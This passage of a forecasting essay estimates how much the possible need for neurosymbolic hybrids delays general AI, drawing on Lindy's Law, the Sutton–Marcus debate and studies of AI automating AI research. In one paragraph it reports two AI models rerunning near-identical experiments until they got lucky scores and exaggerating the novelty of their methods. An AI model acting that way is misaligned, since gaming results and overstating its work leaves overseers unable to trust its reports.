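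AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in July. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them, according to NDTV. The best clue to the method is an anonymous web post, *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, which describes Huawei's entry as an agent system built on the company's openPangu 2.0 Pro model and praises its "tool collaboration". That phrase could refer to anything from a calculator to a proof checker, so the perfect scores are weak evidence for either side of the debate over symbolic components.

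Proof checkers remain valuable even if networks can find proofs without them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician imagines getting a proof in the post from a stranger. She would have to read it carefully for hours to know whether it was right. If the stranger had written it in a formal language, a proof assistant could check the logic for her. General AI may likewise need verifiers so that people can trust its work. But such tools already exist, so needing them is little reason to think that general AI is far off.

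### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and Marcus's answer

Richard Sutton offered a general explanation for results like these in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Scientific American summarises it, researchers since the 1950s have repeatedly tried to build human insights into their programs and lost to systems that used large amounts of computing power for "search and learning".

Search benefits from computing power because a faster computer can try more candidates. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that a checker can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

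1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of success is 1% with one attempt, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500. Nobody has to discover anything new about the problem to get this improvement. Learning benefits too, because more computing power lets a developer train a larger network on more data. But a computer a hundred times as fast would not have given Cyc any more rules while its staff had to write each one by hand.

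Hand-written knowledge can become a handicap. A rule against giving up the queen protects a weak chess program from blunders, but it also stops a stronger program from making a winning sacrifice. Stockfish, the best chess program, pairs a neural network with a symbolic search through the legal moves. In 2023, its developers removed its hand-written formulas for judging positions because the network judged them better, but they kept the search.

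Scientific American mentions Stockfish as a case that critics of Sutton's essay can point to. Stockfish is a counterexample to the view that networks should replace every symbolic part, but it fits the essay, since search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. His lesson is a reason to expect that interpreters, verifiers and search procedures will last, while rules about how to solve particular problems will disappear as networks improve.

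Elaborate scaffolds may be somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues mention that the software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from fifteen to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. They also point out that as Claude improved, Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code but didn't remove them.

Marcus answers that scaling has not delivered what its supporters promised. Larger networks still hallucinate and make reasoning errors, and he argues that a few well-chosen symbolic parts can achieve much more than further scaling. Belle and Marcus likewise reject the idea that "scaling is all you need". This is a good answer to anyone who expected larger networks to be enough by themselves, since reasoning models needed a new kind of training as well as more data, but it is weaker against Sutton, whose lesson covers search as well as learning.

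Marcus and Sutton disagree mainly about knowledge. Marcus wants AI to have a large store of explicit knowledge and explicit models of the world, and Sutton would leave a system to learn what it needs. Cyc's history favours Sutton on writing rules by hand. But a system might also learn explicit rules for itself. In a Nature interview republished by Scientific American, Jiayuan Mao, who built the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, hoped for systems that "invent their own symbolic representation". Such systems would have the symbols Marcus wants without the manual work Sutton objects to.

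In 2020, Marcus proposed four steps toward robust AI: hybrid systems, large-scale knowledge, reasoning, and models of the world. In his essay on Claude Code, he writes that the first step, combining networks with symbols, "has already come to pass" and that the other three will follow in time. He still wants much closer integration than a code interpreter provides. A forecaster who accepts his account should therefore add years only for that integration and the three remaining steps, and should first ask whether improving the networks would take those years anyway.

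## Working out how many years to add to a forecast

Suppose that everything else general AI requires will be ready in N years, and the hybrid it needs will be ready in H years. "Everything else" means better networks, more data and computing power, and the solution to any obstacle that has nothing to do with symbols. If laboratories work on both at once, general AI arrives when the slower of the two is finished, so

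added delay = max(0, H − N)

Suppose the hybrid takes H years to build and everything else general AI needs takes N years. If work on both starts at the same time, the hybrid adds H − N years to the forecast if it takes longer than everything else, and none if it doesn't. If nobody can start on the hybrid until everything else is ready, general AI arrives after N + H years, so the hybrid adds H years.

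### An illustrative example

These numbers are invented to show how the formula works. The probability that general AI needs a hybrid is 0.8, the same probability Marcus gave for symbol manipulation in 2022. N is six years, so everything else is ready at the end of 2032. H is one year if something close to today's LLMs with tools is enough (probability 0.40), five years if general AI needs a larger relative of AlphaProof (0.35), and fifteen years if it needs an architecture that nobody has designed (0.25).

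| Case | Overall probability | Delay if work runs in parallel | Delay if the hybrid comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hybrid needed | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| H = 1 | 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 | 0 | 1 year |
| H = 5 | 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 | 0 | 5 years |
| H = 15 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 9 years | 15 years |
| Expected delay | | 1.8 years | 4.7 years |

If the work is done in parallel, the median delay is zero, because there is an 80% chance of no delay. The expected delay of 1.8 years comes entirely from the fifteen-year case. It would rise to 4.8 years if that case took thirty years instead, and fall to 0.9 years if the fifteen-year case were half as likely. It would stay the same if the one-year hybrid took three years. A forecaster should therefore spend most of the effort estimating how likely a very long build is.

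The expected delay also depends on N. With N = 2, the five-year hybrid causes a delay too, and the expected delay rises to 3.4 years. It falls to 1.0 year with N = 10 and to zero with N = 15. The critique therefore matters most to people with the shortest forecasts. On these numbers, someone who already expects general AI to take fifteen years for other reasons has no reason to add any more.

Real projects fall between the two columns. If work on the hybrid can begin after s years, the delay is max(0, s + H − N). Starting three years from now gives an expected delay of about 3.0 years. Uncertainty about N also raises the expected delay. If N is equally likely to be two or ten, its average is still six, but the expected delay is 2.2 years instead of 1.8, because an N of two adds more delay than an N of ten removes.

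Many decisions depend on the chance of general AI by a particular year more than on an average. If N and H are independent, and p is the probability that a hybrid is necessary,

P(general AI within t years) = P(N ≤ t) × [1 − p + p × P(H ≤ t)]

In the example, the part in square brackets is 0.52 for dates one to five years away and 0.80 for dates five to fifteen years away. A forecaster who, before considering the critique, gave a 30% chance of general AI by the end of 2030 should cut it to about 16%. A 60% chance by the end of 2036 should fall to 48%. So accounting for the critique can nearly halve the chance of general AI in the next few years, even though the median delay is zero.

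### Alexander's estimate from past breakthroughs

The fifteen years in the example were a guess. Scott Alexander and Marcus gave no dates for AGI in their 2022 exchange, but Alexander has since proposed a way to estimate how long a missing idea might take. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can never be AGI, but denies that AGI must therefore be far off.

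Alexander first asks how new the new paradigm must be. He pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree in which today's chatbots share a recent ancestor with one another and a distant one with the networks of the 1960s. He expects the branch that leads to AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. He notes that LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with LLMs and the transformer. The missing advance would then be about as big as the transformer, which dates from 2017, or at most as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

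He estimates the waiting time with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as much longer as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects to wait nine more years for an equally important advance. The same reasoning gives sixteen years for an advance as important as deep learning. He adds that there is a 25% chance of waiting three years or less for an advance like the transformer, and five years or less for one like deep learning.

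These figures follow from a simple formula. If t years have passed since the last such advance,

P(wait longer than x years) = t / (t + x)

The probability that the wait lasts more than x further years is t / (t + x). Setting this to one half gives the median, x = t. Setting it to 75% gives x = t/3, so there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within t/3 years. Setting it to 25% gives x = 3t, so there is a 25% chance that the wait lasts more than 3t years.

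| | As big as the transformer (t = 9) | As big as deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of waiting less than | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| Median wait | 9 years | 16 years |
| 25% chance of waiting more than | 27 years | 48 years |
| 10% chance of waiting more than | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander gives the first two rows but not the last two. He calls Lindy's Law "a useful upper bound" because the number of AI researchers is growing at a record pace, so he expects progress to be faster than the law predicts. But the law gives a one in four chance that the wait will last beyond 2053, so it is hardly an upper bound. His argument does show that the need for a new paradigm isn't enough to rule out general AI in the next decade. The same formula also gives a substantial chance that it will take decades.

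With N = 6, the formula gives a 60% chance that an advance as big as the transformer takes longer than everything else. There is an 80% chance that general AI requires the advance, so the chance of a delay is 0.8 × 60% = 48%. This is just under 50%, so the median delay is still zero. For an advance as big as deep learning, the median delay is 3.6 years.

The formula can't give an expected delay. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that very long waits are likely enough to make this distribution's mean infinite. A forecaster could count every wait of more than fifty years as exactly fifty and get an expected delay of about 9.9 years, or 14.3 with a limit of a hundred. Since the answer would depend on the limit chosen, it is better to use the median and the chance of a long wait.

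Ord also shows that "as long again" can describe either the median wait or the mean wait, and that the two readings are incompatible. If nine years is the mean, the median is only 3.7 years, and the chance of waiting more than nine years is 25%. Alexander's companion post on Astral Codex Ten, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, uses both "on average" and "median" for the rule, but his figures fit the median.

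### When the rule applies

That companion post reserves Lindy's Law for "conditions of true ignorance" and recommends understanding the process instead where possible. Alexander illustrates the law with a geyser. If a sign says the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, a passer-by who knows nothing else should expect another eruption fairly soon. If the sign says 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the passer-by would have had to arrive at the end of an enormous gap between eruptions.

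Ord's derivation of the rule assumes that the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year but unknown, and could be anything from almost zero upward. Each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the chance is low, so the expected wait grows. Very long waits are plausible under the rule only because the yearly chance might be almost zero. A forecaster who is sure that it is at least 5%, given how many people now work on AI, should put at most 2% on a wait of over 81 years, instead of the rule's 10%.

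A bigger problem is that the rule doesn't specify which starting date to use. Alexander's list of landmarks includes step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and counting from there gives a median of two years. For the neurosymbolic critique, one could just as well count from 2001, when Marcus published *The Algebraic Mind*, since the problem he described has been open for at least that long. That gives a median of 25 years, with a 25% chance of less than about eight. This forecast is probably too long, because researchers have done far more work on AI in the past five years than in the twenty before.

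Forecasters can estimate how long a hybrid like AlphaGo or AlphaProof would take to build by looking at how long similar combinations took. Lindy's Law is more useful when they have no such record, as in the fifteen-year case, which requires an architecture that nobody yet knows how to design.

### Whether computing power and laboratories are ready

After researchers find a new idea, they still have to scale it up. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and Alexander says most of that time went into scaling. Laboratories now have enormous amounts of computing power, so he thinks they could quickly devote enough of it to a new paradigm to train models the size of a human brain.

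This is partly right, but his own list includes the 2022 method of training chatbots on human feedback, so the five years also went into learning how to make a language model useful. Computing power also helps only if the new design can use it. A hybrid that adds a verifier to an LLM could use existing data centres almost unchanged, but a design as hard to scale up as DeepMind's Differentiable Neural Computer might make poor use of chips that suit transformers very well.

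Alexander also expects laboratories to switch approaches quickly if LLMs stop improving, after "a few months of confusion" while companies try the proposals they already have. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi's written debate with another researcher, Abram, contains some evidence for this. Abram had become more confident of short timelines partly because OpenAI and others had already changed course twice, with chat training in November 2022 and reasoning models in September 2024.

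However, both changes kept the transformer and started from an LLM that the company had already trained. They suggest that a laboratory would quickly adopt a hybrid containing an LLM, but are weaker evidence that it would abandon LLMs for something like Voss's design.

Part of Alexander's argument is also in some tension with the short delay he expects. He says that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten agreed that the full effort will begin only when scaling stalls. If so, much of the work on a deep hybrid will happen late, and the expected delay in the example moves from 1.8 years toward 4.7. Alexander can still expect a short delay because he thinks the necessary ideas are already "lying around". If they aren't, the companies' reluctance to look for them now is a reason to add years. Goertzel, Voss and LeCun are already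 working on alternatives, though with far less money than the leading laboratories spend on LLMs.

Tsvi gives a different reason to expect a long wait. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a vast search and people mostly haven't found. A listener compared this to whack-a-mole, with a new obstacle appearing whenever researchers remove one. Abram answered that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like.

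Retries help, but several missing ideas would still take longer than one. Suppose a hybrid needs three independent ideas, each with the 1, 5 and 15-year probabilities from the example. The chance of having all three within five years is 0.75³, or about 42%, compared with 75% for one. Even if people work on all three at once, the expected delay rises from 1.8 to about 4.2 years. This possibility is not just theoretical, since Marcus's 2020 list has three steps still to come after the basic hybrid. But any step that better networks would complete anyway belongs in N.

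### Could seven years be enough?

Users of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, also disagreed about how long it would take to get from a new idea to general AI. Bouchard (2025) wrote in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that even if someone found the right paradigm soon, it was "extremely unlikely" to get from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed that LLMs won't become AGI, but he objected to the seven-year claim. He asked readers to imagine someone in 2018 making a prediction about a paradigm that then amounted to a paper or two. This person predicts that within seven years, companies will have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it, researchers will have written 40,000 papers about it, and its models will pass PhD exams and solve olympiad problems. Byrnes wrote that anyone would have called this extremely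 unlikely, yet LLMs did it. He thought the next paradigm could grow even faster, because researchers now have much more computing power and better software.

Bouchard answered that LLMs had not become AGI in those seven years. Most people who expect them to become AGI thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. Another participant doubted that tools designed for today's networks would suit a different paradigm. Byrnes agreed that some wouldn't, but said that scientists already use JAX, a deep learning tool, for other kinds of computation.

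Byrnes then distinguished a weak claim, that seven years might not be enough, from a strong one, that the chance of seven years being enough is below 10%. He accepted the weak claim but saw no argument for the strong one. Some developments in AI have taken less than seven years and others more, so he would start from about even odds.

Bouchard called the strong claim an intuition from watching AI progress and gave several examples to support it. By Bouchard's dates, 41 years passed between the invention of back-propagation in 1970 and the network that made deep learning famous in 2011. LeCun said in 2024 that his own plan for human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". He had published the plan in 2022, so his estimate implies a total of at least twelve years. Richard Sutton, who had a different plan from 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030.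 Bouchard also thought that people with unusual ideas struggle to get funding.

Byrnes has the stronger argument. LLMs are a single, spectacular example, so they can't show that seven years is typical. But Bouchard's argument requires seven years to be nearly impossible. Computers in 1970 were far too slow for anyone to see how useful back-propagation was, so most of the 41 years are a poor guide to how long an idea that appears today would take. LeCun's estimate is a good reason not to expect seven years, but only weak evidence that the probability is close to zero.

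A few weeks later, Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand, which makes the gap even wider. If Alexander is right that there is a 25% chance of finding the new paradigm within three years, the chance of turning it into AGI in the remaining three and a half years would have to be below 0.4%. A forecaster can reject Alexander's 25%, but would then need a reason to think the search is almost hopeless.

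Byrnes isn't confident that AGI will come soon, and his median forecast was somewhat later than 2032. He and Bouchard agree that LLMs aren't enough, but their forecasts are very far apart because they disagree about H.

### Whether AI will speed up the search

Alexander expects AI to contribute to its own development, which would shorten H. The most direct test of whether it can is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that could match SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the SDPO paper and couldn't use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips for experiments.

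Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, or 35% on the most generous reading. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and both exaggerated the novelty of their methods. People therefore had to check everything, which reduces the time that such research saves.

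Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. So part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea, in addition to having one. But Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and say models from a year earlier would have done far worse. And SDPO is an improvement to existing training, a much smaller step than a new kind of hybrid.

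AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar pattern in two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results. Agents do much better when a program can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception and flattery, which existing tests can score. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

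An unreliable researcher can still be useful if it is cheap enough to run many times. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5, now an old model, three times on each of five research tasks. Only one of the fifteen attempts improved on the methods the agent started with, but that one also beat the human solution. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 15 chance of success, fifty attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. But some tasks may be beyond the agent however often it tries, and somebody has to recognise the successful attempt.

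Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues for a large effect in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He says AI can already automate a major part of AI research, and his evidence is that most people he meets at leading laboratories now write their code entirely through AI. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, he grants that there is little evidence that AI can produce paradigm-shifting insights. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude can handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

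A hybrid needs both engineering and ideas, so how much AI speeds up the work depends on the share of each. Suppose that half of a fifteen-year project is engineering and AI makes that half five times as fast. The engineering then takes 1.5 years and the rest still takes 7.5, so H falls to nine years. If N stayed at six, the delay would fall from nine years to three. But AI would speed up the work on networks as well. If N fell in the same proportion, to 3.6 years, the delay would be 5.4 years.

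AI could even increase the added delay, because agents can optimise the scores that network training produces, and a search for a new architecture often produces no such scores. If N fell from six years to two but H only from fifteen to twelve, the delay would grow from nine years to ten, although general AI would arrive three years earlier. Ho and Whitfill, also of Epoch AI, warn that estimates of how much automated researchers would speed up AI progress rest on less reliable data than most people realise.

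AI may speed up the research most once everything else is ready. By then, it would match people at all intellectual work except what the hybrid is supposed to add, and companies could run huge numbers of copies. If that made the remaining research three times as fast, a nine-year delay would shrink to three years, and the expected delay in the example would fall from 1.8 years to 0.6. But the missing ability might be one that researchers need to find a new paradigm. That is plausible if AI still can't invent new concepts, and much less plausible if it only lacks reliable bookkeeping.

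### Errors that distort the estimate

A forecaster can easily count one obstacle twice. Several readers of Alexander's post suspected that the missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. Voss also says LLMs lack this ability, and he proposes a neurosymbolic design to provide it. A forecaster who has already included four years for continual learning in N should not add time for it again in H.

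Adding a neurosymbolic delay to someone else's forecast can also count the same work twice. Chollet expects general AI in the early 2030s and thinks it will need guided program search, so his date already includes the time to build it. Goertzel's forecast also includes time for building a hybrid system. Adding a delay makes sense only for forecasts that assume neural networks will be enough.

Good news can be double-counted too. Someone might cite the success of LLMs using Python both to lower the probability that general AI needs a hybrid and to raise the probability that the hybrid takes only a year. If Python counts as part of a hybrid, its success is evidence about H, not about whether general AI needs a hybrid.

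Adding an expected delay to a single date also doesn't give the likely year. In the example, general AI arrives at the end of 2032 with 80% probability and at the end of 2041 with 20%. Adding the expected delay of 1.8 years to the end of 2032 gives autumn 2034, a date with zero probability in the example.

N and H must refer to the same standard of general AI. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought that many people use "general AI" to mean AI that can replace an average office worker at lower cost. N may be smaller under that standard than under Chollet's stricter definition, and a deep hybrid may be less necessary. Combining N from the office-worker standard with H from Chollet's would produce a long delay that applies to neither standard.

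### What should change the estimate

Some observations would affect the need for a hybrid, and others how long it takes to build.

| Observation | What it changes | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Networks without a separate symbolic engine learn and keep new concepts over months of work | A hybrid is less likely to be necessary | Shorter |
| Networks stop improving at this for several years, despite serious effort | A hybrid is more likely to be necessary | Longer |
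| A deep hybrid improves steadily with more computing power, as LLMs have | H falls | Shorter |
| Well-funded attempts at deep hybrids keep failing | H rises | Longer |
| AI invents a training method as good as an unseen human one | H and N both fall | Usually shorter |
| Everything else is ready sooner than expected | N falls | Longer, though general AI comes no later |

Recent results bear on the first row. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI gets better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and reported that models struggled to learn from experience. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have since become the first to improve substantially over ten games. This should lower the probability that general AI needs a deep hybrid, but only slightly,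 because ten games provide much less experience than months in a job, and a board game has fixed rules.

A lack of announcements about deep hybrids is harder to interpret. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests that we may see less progress in some fields partly because companies keep it confidential, and considers this plausible for AI algorithms. Marcus suspects the same of neurosymbolic work. A forecaster should therefore raise H more for a published failure than for a year without announcements.
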